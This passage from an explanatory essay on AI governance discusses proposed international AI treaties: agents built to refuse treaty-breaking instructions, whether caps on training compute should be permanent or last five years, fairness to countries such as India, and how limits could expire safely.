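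*Treaty-Following AI* mainly proposes that governments build their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. If agents came to do much of a state's work, this might make secret violations harder to organise. A government that wanted to cheat could still switch to agents without the restriction, so other states would need a way to check which agents it was running.

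### Whether an agreement should last

A lasting AI treaty is desirable only if its terms are worth keeping, and it could preserve the advantages of the countries that have chips now. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, other members can suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. The treaty would also prohibit research into more efficient AI chips and restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. A country such as India, which is only starting to build a chip industry, would agree to stay behind for as long as the United States and China thought necessary.

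The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for this objection. It recognises five nuclear powers and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. When the members made it permanent in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons lost a deadline they could have used to press for disarmament. India has always refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory. Aarne and Petrie would give smaller states a shared key, so that chips could not accept new rules without those states' consent. This would make the system fairer, but the additional veto would make its rules harder to update.

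A permanent treaty could also preserve mistakes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so they choose a low limit. By their figures, developing DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they consider a race to superintelligence a greater danger to freedom.

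An agreement may not need to last long. Five years could give engineers time to build the verification devices that a stronger treaty would need, safety researchers time to catch up, and governments time to negotiate with the countries they had left out. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They still want an unlimited term, because the safety problems may take much longer to solve and leaders can always end a long pause early. Under their draft, however, ending it would require both Washington and Beijing to agree.

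A short agreement also has to end safely. If the world's stock of compute kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, and developers subject to a cap could prepare enormous training runs for its expiry. Finke's plan to raise the cap in steps would reduce the jump when the cap expired. Drafters could also let the limits on training expire after five years unless members renewed them, while the chip registry and inspections continued indefinitely. Keeping the records would hold poorer countries back less than a permanent cap would, and governments would not have to reconstruct them if they later decided they needed limits again.
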